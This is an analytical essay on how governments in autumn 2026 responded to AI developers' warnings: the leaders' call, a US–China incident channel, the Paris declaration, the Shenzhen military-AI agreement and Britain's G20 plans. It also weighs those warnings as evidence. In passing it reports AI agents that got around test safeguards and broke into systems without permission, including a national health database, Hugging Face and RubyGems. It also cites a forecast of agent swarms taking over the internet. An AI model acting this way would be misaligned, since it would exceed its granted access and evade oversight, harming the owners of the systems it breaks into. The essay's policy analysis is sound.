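Other leaders had used the same argument on 21 September, the day before Guterres's address, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, head the signatories. The first list, which remained open to others, had the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. France, Britain and Brazil were not on it, and Roytburg notes that the United States and China did not support the call.

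The leaders recalled that capable AI systems had recently got around test safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. They also wrote that "leading scientists and executives are warning" that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. They concluded that industry, governments and society "must act now".

This version of Guterres's argument is stronger because it also rests on incidents, which would still justify the call if every executive withdrew the warning. The leaders also named scientists before executives, so a reader who distrusts the companies can rely on the scientists instead. Two days later, one signatory, Australia's prime minister Anthony Albanese, disclosed the OpenAI agent's intrusion into his government's health database.

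The leaders may have heard what Guterres told reporters on 16 September, but his Assembly address came too late to influence the text. Amodei's essay was older than both and had been widely reported, so it may have influenced the leaders and Guterres separately.

They asked for three things:

1. Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory tests before release and evaluation by outsiders with enough access to judge the risks.
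2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when a model crosses an agreed threshold of capability.

The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described these as binding safety measures, but the call is not binding and does not specify who would make the tests mandatory. The threshold idea is close to the advance agreement on which signs of danger matter that Guterres had suggested to reporters. Under the leaders' proposal, however, states would only have to meet when a model crossed the threshold, and nobody would have to slow down.

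Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, welcomed the week's calls for pacing and coordination but added that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions" (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). His concern was reasonable, because governments can explore an institution for years without creating it.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

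Trump received Xi in Washington at the end of the same week. Late on Friday 25 September, the White House announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and open a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had focused on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before. Bessent had made his proposal for the channel public two days before Guterres spoke.

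The White House also said that both sides would now call AI "super intelligence", or SI. China's State Council confirmed the rest of the agreement the next day but called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The new name could cause trouble because researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems that do not exist yet. An "SI incident" therefore sounds like a catastrophe, when the American government means any serious accident with AI.

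The two governments have not explained what counts as an incident or what each would have to tell the other, and Berkowitz writes that both points are unclear. Suppose an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test. Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack, and Beijing might then not retaliate. But the company would first have to tell Washington, and Washington would have to decide that a break-in at a hospital was important enough to report.

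The channel may be most useful during a military crisis, when each side is most likely to mistake an accident for an attack. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

Neither government cited the developers' warnings as a reason in the texts announcing the agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* mentions weeks of calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics, but this is background supplied by the journalist, and no official confirmed a connection. The two presidents also disagreed about the danger. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said that AI must develop under human control.

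A president who thought the existential threat was a hoax still agreed to an incident channel. These positions are consistent, because a government has reason to want a way to explain itself if it believes only that AI systems sometimes malfunction across borders and that a rival might misunderstand. Governments can therefore agree on information-sharing more easily than Guterres's argument suggests, since they don't have to accept the developers' larger fears.

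The channel is also the nearest equivalent to the Cold War arrangements that Guterres had recalled in the Assembly. It was easier to set up outside the UN because only two governments had to agree, and neither had to accept a role for anyone else. But it excludes the other 191 member states, so Australia, for example, would have learned nothing through it about the agent in its health database.

### The Paris declaration of 9 November

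In November France tried to turn the Security Council's discussion into commitments. Macron held a meeting in Paris and by video with about 50 participants, including Altman and Amodei. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries as signatories (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, but the Dutch government signed the text, so its list of governments is more likely to be right.

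Bessent took part in the discussion, Stanciuc reports, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta.

The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to share timely information about serious incidents. The developers promised to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and build mechanisms to shut down the models under their control, even during training.

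Governments and companies cited the Council meeting of 23 September and the leaders' call as groundwork. They did not give the developers' warnings as a reason, but the meeting and the call both rested partly on such warnings, so the connection is indirect. Guterres had cited the companies' warnings as evidence, while in Paris Macron treated the companies as parties to an agreement and let them sign next to governments.

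The governments made one commitment about future warnings, promising secure and confidential channels through which AI companies' employees can report systemic risks without fear of losing their jobs or being sued. Jacob Coxon had to resign and post on X to make his complaint. If the channels work, governments may hear from people like him earlier and in more detail, though the public may hear less.

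The French Center for AI Safety, which had helped to organise the red lines appeal, said that the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc observes that it contains no shared limits on risk. Another weakness is that the signatories promised to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For OpenAI and Anthropic the most important authority is American, and it had not signed. France can press those companies over the products they sell in Europe but has much less influence over what they train in the United States.

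On 10 November the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference, took up one of Guterres's less controversial demands. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates and other countries joined a declaration on AI and children, and that attendees were told children must never be exposed to untested models. As in Guterres's address, the demand did not depend on the developers' warnings.

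### The talks in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi were both in Shenzhen on 19 November for the leaders' meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). In public, Trump again opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi again urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

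After returning to Washington, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, report that he counted this among the trip's major achievements.

*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". That wording is loose, since a single drone that picks its own target may not count as a major action. A person can also be "involved" in a decision by approving hundreds of targets an hour without really examining any of them.

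Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week later neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The two countries had made a narrower promise in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement covers more kinds of weapons, but its terms are less clear.

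In the remarks Faisal quotes, Bessent did not give the developers' warnings as a reason for the Shenzhen agreement. They would have been a weak reason, because Coxon and Amodei mainly feared what AI might do against its makers' wishes, while the agreement is about what generals might deliberately hand over to it. The agreement is closer to Guterres's demand that life-and-death decisions stay with people.

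### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain, which will lead the G20 in 2027, cited the developers' warnings more clearly than any other government as its reason for a specific plan. Ed Miliband endorsed the executives' warnings in the Security Council, then said Britain would make control of AI central to its G20 presidency. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain still intended to take international AI standards to the G20 after the Paris meeting in November.

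The G20 has some advantages over the UN for this purpose. The United States and China are both members, as are most of the other countries with large AI industries, and a group that small can negotiate a text faster than 193 states. Its members, including the United States during Trump's first term, already endorsed a set of non-binding AI principles in 2019.

Miliband wanted more than principles. ABC News reports that his aim was a "single set of global standards", which every G20 member would have to accept because the group works by consensus. The American government had just rejected new global structures. Britain might persuade Washington to accept common tests that each country applies to its own companies, but it is much less likely to get agreement on an outside body that checks the results. Most developing countries would again be absent from the talks, although the African Union,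 a member since 2023, could speak for some of them.

### What became of Guterres's requests

By early December, governments had taken up several of Guterres's requests in some form, usually outside the UN and often for their own reasons. The table compares each request with the closest step that autumn.

| Guterres's request | Closest step by governments | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Share information on safety risks | US–China incident channel; promises on reporting in Paris | The channel has no public definition of an incident, and neither power signed in Paris |
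| Cooperate on testing | Common evaluation framework promised in Paris | The signatories still have to write it |
| Prepare for responsible pacing | Leaders' proposal to meet when models cross thresholds | No duty to slow down |
| AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight | Leaders' call to explore an international institution | No commitment to create one |
| Protect children | French declaration in November | Depends on what each government does at home |
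| Keep life-and-death decisions with people | Shenzhen agreement | Neither side has explained how it will work |
| Include developing countries | South Korea's planned AI hub | One country's project |

Governments did the least about pacing, which depends most on the developers' alarm. The leaders' call, the Paris declaration and the two American-Chinese agreements do not ask any company to develop AI more slowly. Anthropic, at least, went further than governments and delayed some of its own work in November. The leaders who signed the call repeated the developers' warning about speed but asked for tests and reports, which are easier for a government to defend to voters who want the benefits of AI.

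The framework was still a proposal in late November, when Guterres gave states a year to develop it. The Paris signatories promised a similar-sounding "common framework" for managing the risks of frontier models, but they did not mention his proposal or give the UN a role. If they produce theirs first, UN members could adopt it instead of writing their own. Countries that had no part in writing it may then object that a few rich governments and American companies have already decided its contents.

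The deadline Guterres set falls in his successor's first year. Governments could discuss the framework at the Global Dialogue in May 2027 but cannot negotiate binding rules there.

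## Do developers' warnings justify action by governments?

Guterres argued from the developers' warnings to their knowledge, and from there to the duty of governments. His argument also needs two things he did not say: that the developers have nothing to gain by raising the alarm, and that their alarm makes the danger probable. With those added, it has five steps, three premises and two conclusions:

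1. Developers are warning that AI is dangerous.
2. They know the systems best.
3. They are speaking against their own interest.
4. So the danger is probably real.
5. So governments must act, and act together.

### Not every developer is warning

Guterres cited developers who warn about AI but left out those who don't. On 15 September, the day before Guterres's press conference, Amodei was in San Francisco repeating his call for a slowdown, while Jensen Huang, then the head of the chip maker Nvidia, gave the opposite advice: "Run as fast as you can." Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes both. Yann LeCun told the Security Council in 2024 that there was no evidence of an existential risk.

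The argument holds despite this disagreement if its premise is only that many leading developers are worried, which is true. Huang was not neutral either, because slower development would probably reduce sales of Nvidia's chips. The disagreement still matters because a government that counts the warnings as evidence has to count the reassurances too.

### Building AI and forecasting harm are different skills

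The engineers who build a model know what it did in tests, which precautions failed and how much of its behaviour they can explain. But whether later models will cause a catastrophe also depends on how criminals use them, how well other people defend their computers and what governments do in the meantime, and engineers have no special knowledge of these.

Altman had warned of an AI jobs apocalypse, but by May 2026 he admitted that he had been "pretty wrong", as Ingham (2026) recalls in *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race*. He knew his company's models as well as anyone but still misjudged their effect on employment.

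AI experts disagree about the danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranging from 99 per cent, from the researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to practically zero, from LeCun. The paper's survey found that many experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about safety worried least. This weakens the reassurances of engineers who have never studied AI safety, but it does not prove the worried experts right, since people who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to read about it.

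In 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI's future would go "really, really badly" at one in four, according to Swenson (2026) in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. But in his November 2026 essay, Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because how people build and govern AI can raise or lower the risk. If so, his estimate is partly a guess about what other companies and governments will decide, and he has inside knowledge only of his own company.

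A government can avoid much of this difficulty by relying on developers only for what they are well placed to know. Developers say they cannot yet reliably control or explain their most capable systems. Independent scientists support this claim. The UN's Scientific Panel reached a similar conclusion, and Bengio told the Security Council that outside experts had confirmed the misbehaviour of summer 2026. This is enough to justify independent tests and incident reports, which would also help show whether the developers' forecasts are accurate.

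### Whether the companies gain from warning

A statement against interest is one that appears to harm the person who makes it. People often trust such statements more because the speaker has no obvious reason to invent them. For example, if the owner of a chemical plant says its fumes are poisonous, they probably are.

AI is a harder case because the abilities that make a model dangerous also make it valuable. Security firms and armies will pay for a model that can break into well-defended computers. Critics therefore suspect that the warnings also serve as advertising, and Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that people had accused Anthropic of hype.

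Amodei's November essay gives the critics some support. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that customers and the media sometimes respond similarly. He presents this as good news because it pushes other companies to be careful. But a reputation for caution also helps Anthropic hire people and probably sell its products.

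Other critics complain that the warnings frighten people, which is usually bad for sales. Senator Bernie Moreno called Amodei's comments before Anthropic's stock market listing "panic-inducing" (Stan 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). David Sacks, who was Trump's chief adviser on AI until March 2026 and now chairs his council of science advisers, also used the word "panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. To prove the marketing charge, critics would have to show that the warnings attract more customers and investors than they put off, which is difficult because many other things affect a company's sales.

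#### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic repeated its warnings in the document it filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The same list of risks covers the company's relations with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation.

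Shareholders can sue a company that misleads them in an IPO filing, which is a reason to take its warnings there more seriously than those in a speech. But Anthropic's lawyers also have good reason to list every danger they can think of, because investors cannot easily complain later about a risk the company disclosed. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words on risks in Anthropic's filing, against 15,600 in Meta's. The length proves little, since the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words and few people think quantum computers endanger humanity.

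In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought Anthropic had played down the danger. He found only brief mentions of existential risk in the filing. He also found that Anthropic's core business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it didn't. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that companies should pursue this process "very carefully, if at all".

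Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion in hand and about $800 billion in commitments for computing power. It could therefore afford a delay of some months, but a halt of several years could ruin it, because it needs large revenues to meet those commitments. Amodei asked for something much closer to the short delay. He also wanted rivals to slow down at the same time, which would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His proposal is against Anthropic's interest because it postpones income, but he designed it to cost the company as little as possible.

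According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said in the filing that it would accept embedded evaluators even if other companies did not, but that the rest of pacing had to apply to the whole industry. Five weeks later it delayed some of its own work anyway. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The clearest example is its refusal to drop its limits on military use, which put a $200 million contract at risk.

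#### OpenAI's postponed listing

In June, OpenAI had submitted its own paperwork for a listing, and investors expected it to go public in 2026. Altman ruled that out in an interview published the same day as Amodei's essay. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quotes him saying that OpenAI had a lot to do first, including "what is going to be required for safety and alignment".

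OpenAI's postponement of such a large sale of shares was prudent, but it was also convenient, so it is weak evidence of sincerity. A company that delays a sale for safety's sake makes a sacrifice that advertising would not require. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company's computers, so it was a bad time to ask investors for money anyway. Ingham also quotes Altman as saying that "we don't feel pressure" to list, which suggests that OpenAI gave up less by waiting than an outsider might assume.

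Employees usually have less to gain from a warning than chief executives do. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger admitted while still working there that the company had no plan yet. Neither was announcing a product or proposing a law that would help the company. If governments want warnings that go against the speaker's own interests, they should look first to employees like these.

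### The charge of regulatory capture

Even a sincere warning can lead to rules that benefit the companies they are meant to restrain. Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he says but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of everyone.

Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators. He asks who would pay them and how much, given that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth of that for similar work alongside its staff will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Amodei modelled the idea on bank supervisors, but they have legal authority.

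Sacks makes a similar complaint from the political right. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he said in October that a safety bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress and would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The draft treats a model as frontier AI if training it takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. As computing power gets cheaper, smaller companies will exceed that threshold with models no longer near the frontier. They would then face the same requirements as a company with $131 billion, which can easily afford to meet them.

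Both complaints are about the remedy, and neither shows that the warning is false. If a government believed Amodei, it could pay evaluators from public funds and forbid them to join the company for some years afterwards. It could also let a regulator raise the threshold as frontier models advance. If Anthropic opposed such changes, that would be much better evidence of capture than its request for regulation.

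### Why audiences trust reluctant witnesses

Psychologists have tested whether people believe a speaker more when he seems to argue against his own side. In an experiment that Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published in 1978, students received a politician's speech against a company that was polluting a river. Some students learned that he had a business background or was speaking to the company's supporters. Others learned that he was an environmentalist or was speaking to environmentalists. The students found the same speech less biased and more persuasive when they had expected him to defend the company.

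Communication researchers call this reluctant testimony. Bill Clinton used it in a 1996 presidential debate when he attacked Bob Dole's tax plan by citing Senator Al D'Amato, who was helping to run Dole's campaign. In a later experiment, reluctant and objective sources both persuaded people more than biased sources did, with no significant difference between the two. People also trusted the biased sources less and had more unfavourable thoughts about what they said.

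These results help explain the appeal of citing the developers' alarm in a speech. They also suggest that Guterres would have lost little by citing independent scientists instead, at least with governments that consider the UN's Scientific Panel objective. None of this research addresses whether reluctant witnesses are right.

The advantage is also easy to undermine. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* reports two experiments, the first with college students and the second with a sample much more representative of the American population. Participants lost as much confidence in a scientist's claim when they heard of a conflict of interest as when they heard criticism of the evidence. Opponents of AI regulation can therefore weaken Guterres's case by mentioning Anthropic's share sale, without discussing any incidents.

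### How far a warning should move a government

A calculation can show how much the strength of a warning as evidence depends on the developers' motives. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a government initially sees a 10 per cent chance of serious danger. Suppose also that developers warn 80 per cent of the time when the danger is serious and 20 per cent of the time when it is not, because some people worry too easily. Imagine 1,000 technologies that fit this description. The second column of figures assumes that warnings also bring publicity and favourable rules, so that developers warn 60 per cent of the time even when there is no serious danger.

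| | Developers gain little from warning | Developers gain a lot from warning |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 100 serious dangers | 80 | 80 |
| Warnings about the other 900 technologies | 180 | 540 |
| All warnings | 260 | 620 |
| Share of warnings that are right | about 31% | about 13% |

A warning therefore raises the government's estimate from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent in the first case, but only to about 13 per cent in the second. The size of the increase depends on how much more often developers warn when the danger is serious than when it isn't. They warn four times as often in the first case, but only a third more often in the second.

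Neither result reaches 50 per cent, so a warning alone is not enough for a government with this starting estimate to conclude that the danger is "probably real". A government that started at 30 per cent would reach 63 per cent after a warning from the more reliable developers. If an equally reliable developer said there was no serious danger, the two statements would cancel out, and a government that started at 10 per cent would be back where it began.

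But even an improbable danger can justify action. Suppose that the harm would cost 100 units and that a measure would halve its probability. The measure is then worth about 15 units if the danger has a 31 per cent chance of being serious, and about 6 units if the chance is 13 per cent. Shared tests and incident reports would be worthwhile in both cases if they cost 2 or 3 units. An industry-wide slowdown that cost 10 units would be worthwhile only at 31 per cent, the figure that applies if the developers had little to gain from warning. Doubts about their motives therefore matter most for pacing, the most expensive measure that Guterres asked for.

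#### Three executives are not three witnesses

Amodei, Altman and Musk agreed within a day that AI development should slow down. If their three warnings were independent and as reliable as those of the developers in the first column, together they would raise the estimate from 10 to 88 per cent. A similar warning from a fourth executive would raise it to 97 per cent.

That calculation is valid only if each witness forms a view separately. Altman and Musk were replying to Amodei's essay, and all three knew about the same incidents. Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, so he was not simply repeating Amodei's view. But once a rival had publicly called for caution, refusing to agree would have made him look reckless. Suppose that, after Amodei's warning, there was a 90 per cent chance that Altman would agree if the danger was serious and a 75 per cent chance if it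 was not. His agreement then raises the estimate only from 31 to 35 per cent.

A warning from someone with different evidence and incentives would add more. Two examples would be a leading Chinese developer calling for a slowdown and LeCun changing his mind.

The documented incidents are also better evidence than further endorsements, because they do not depend on anyone's opinion. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has confirmed its agents took part in a May attack on RubyGems, a service programmers use to share code. That was about two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic has reported four cases of its own. So many cases in one year make a fluke unlikely. But they do not establish how serious the danger is, because, as the Scientific Panel pointed out, careless security could produce the same incidents.

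### Why don't the developers simply stop?

Sacks replied to executives who wanted to slow down that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He also told them to stop asking for an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel".

The two demands are hard to meet together, because competition law may forbid the agreement he recommended. Sacks evidently thought the companies needed no exemption. If he is right, the government could say so officially, and the companies would lose one of their excuses.

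Amodei gives three reasons for continuing to develop AI: authoritarian states might otherwise build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. The first reason holds only while other countries have a chance of catching up. The third is hard to reconcile with the warnings, although he can answer that safe development is possible but needs more time.

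A company that keeps building something it calls dangerous may be hypocritical and still be right about the danger. Its conduct is evidence of how firmly its leaders believe the warning, so a government may reasonably lower its estimate of the danger a little. But if each company continues because it fears that the others will, none of them can solve the problem alone, while a rule that applies to all of them could. Sacks's reply is therefore a stronger criticism of the companies than of the case for government action.

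Sacks wanted product liability, meaning that companies pay for the damage their products cause, instead of having officials approve models in advance. Constantin points out that from 9 December 2026 the European Union will treat software as a product under strict liability, so victims will not have to prove that the maker was careless. Liability is a serious alternative because it works whether or not anyone believes the developers. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns. The threat of lawsuits may prevent a break-in at a hospital, but it gives a company too little reason to avoid a small chance of a disaster whose damages would be many times what it owns.

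For that reason, governments do not rely on lawsuits alone to keep aircraft safe. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Nick Reese, a former US Department of Homeland Security official, said that people do not tolerate airline crashes "but we do tolerate significant AI failures".

### The lawsuit that quotes the warnings

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to prevent Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new frontier models. Swenson reports that the nonprofits relied on documented attacks by AI systems and on the companies' own admissions that AI could someday destroy humanity. They argued that "no other industry" may treat unsafe products as inevitable.

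The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), their complaint invokes California's Unfair Competition Law and lists five practices as unlawful, including using AI to improve AI and developing superintelligence. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the case and no defendant had filed a response.

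American courts generally allow plaintiffs to use a defendant's own statements against it, whatever its reason for making them. The nonprofits therefore don't have to prove that Amodei or Altman was sincere, but they must show that the companies broke the law and that the nonprofits lost money or property as a result. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. The companies can answer that they were describing a possible future danger, which they are trying to reduce, and that no statute forbids research into more capable models.

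The plaintiffs quote the executives in support of a halt, which goes well beyond the slower development under common rules that the executives asked for. A court order would also apply to five American companies while their Chinese competitors carried on, which is the kind of isolated pause that Guterres said would not work.

The case changes the incentives behind later warnings, whatever the court decides. An executive who calls AI a threat to humanity now gives plaintiffs another statement to quote. Warnings made after November 2026 are therefore more clearly against the speaker's own interest than earlier ones and deserve somewhat more weight. There may also be fewer warnings, because company lawyers will advise against them.

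### From danger to joint action: the nuclear comparison

A government that accepts the danger can still act alone, as the United States did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Guterres argued for joint action by recalling that nuclear rivals cooperated during the Cold War, but he did not mention that they did so only after a long period of failure.

Scientists who helped build the atomic bomb also warned about it. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago, led by James Franck, urged the American government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. The committee predicted an arms race and thought that other countries might catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need up to twenty years, but it tested its first bomb in August 1949. The scientists were right about how long other physicists would need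 to repeat their work, a technical question close to their expertise. AI developers are similarly qualified to estimate how soon a rival could match their models, but less qualified to predict what people will do with those models.

The atomic scientists were stronger witnesses than AI executives because they had no company to promote and because nobody could doubt the bomb's power after Hiroshima. They had some success in the United States, where they lobbied against military control of atomic energy and Congress put it under a civilian commission in 1946.

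Joint action failed that same year. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with the uranium mines, and inspect every country. No government could use a veto to protect itself from punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

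The American and Soviet governments both knew how dangerous the atomic bomb was, but they disagreed about who should give something up first and who would be ahead afterwards. Amodei's plan for AI raises the same problem, because he wants China to accept limits while the United States keeps its best chips from Chinese companies. Stronger warnings from developers would not remove that disagreement.

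The agreements that rivals eventually reached were narrower and easier to check. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when urgent messages had taken hours to arrive. The 1963 test ban treaty covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from far away. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on inspectors, but mainly in countries without nuclear weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, which each side could count from space.

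By this standard, the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is the kind of joint action that rivals accept first. Limits on very large data centres might come next, since buildings that use so much electricity are hard to hide. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder to verify, like a ban on underground nuclear tests, because the work happens out of sight.

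The first of these Cold War agreements came eighteen years after Hiroshima. Amodei thinks a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet by September 2027. If he is even roughly right, governments cannot wait for a treaty before they act, and those with frontier companies would themselves have to begin by testing and restraining those companies.
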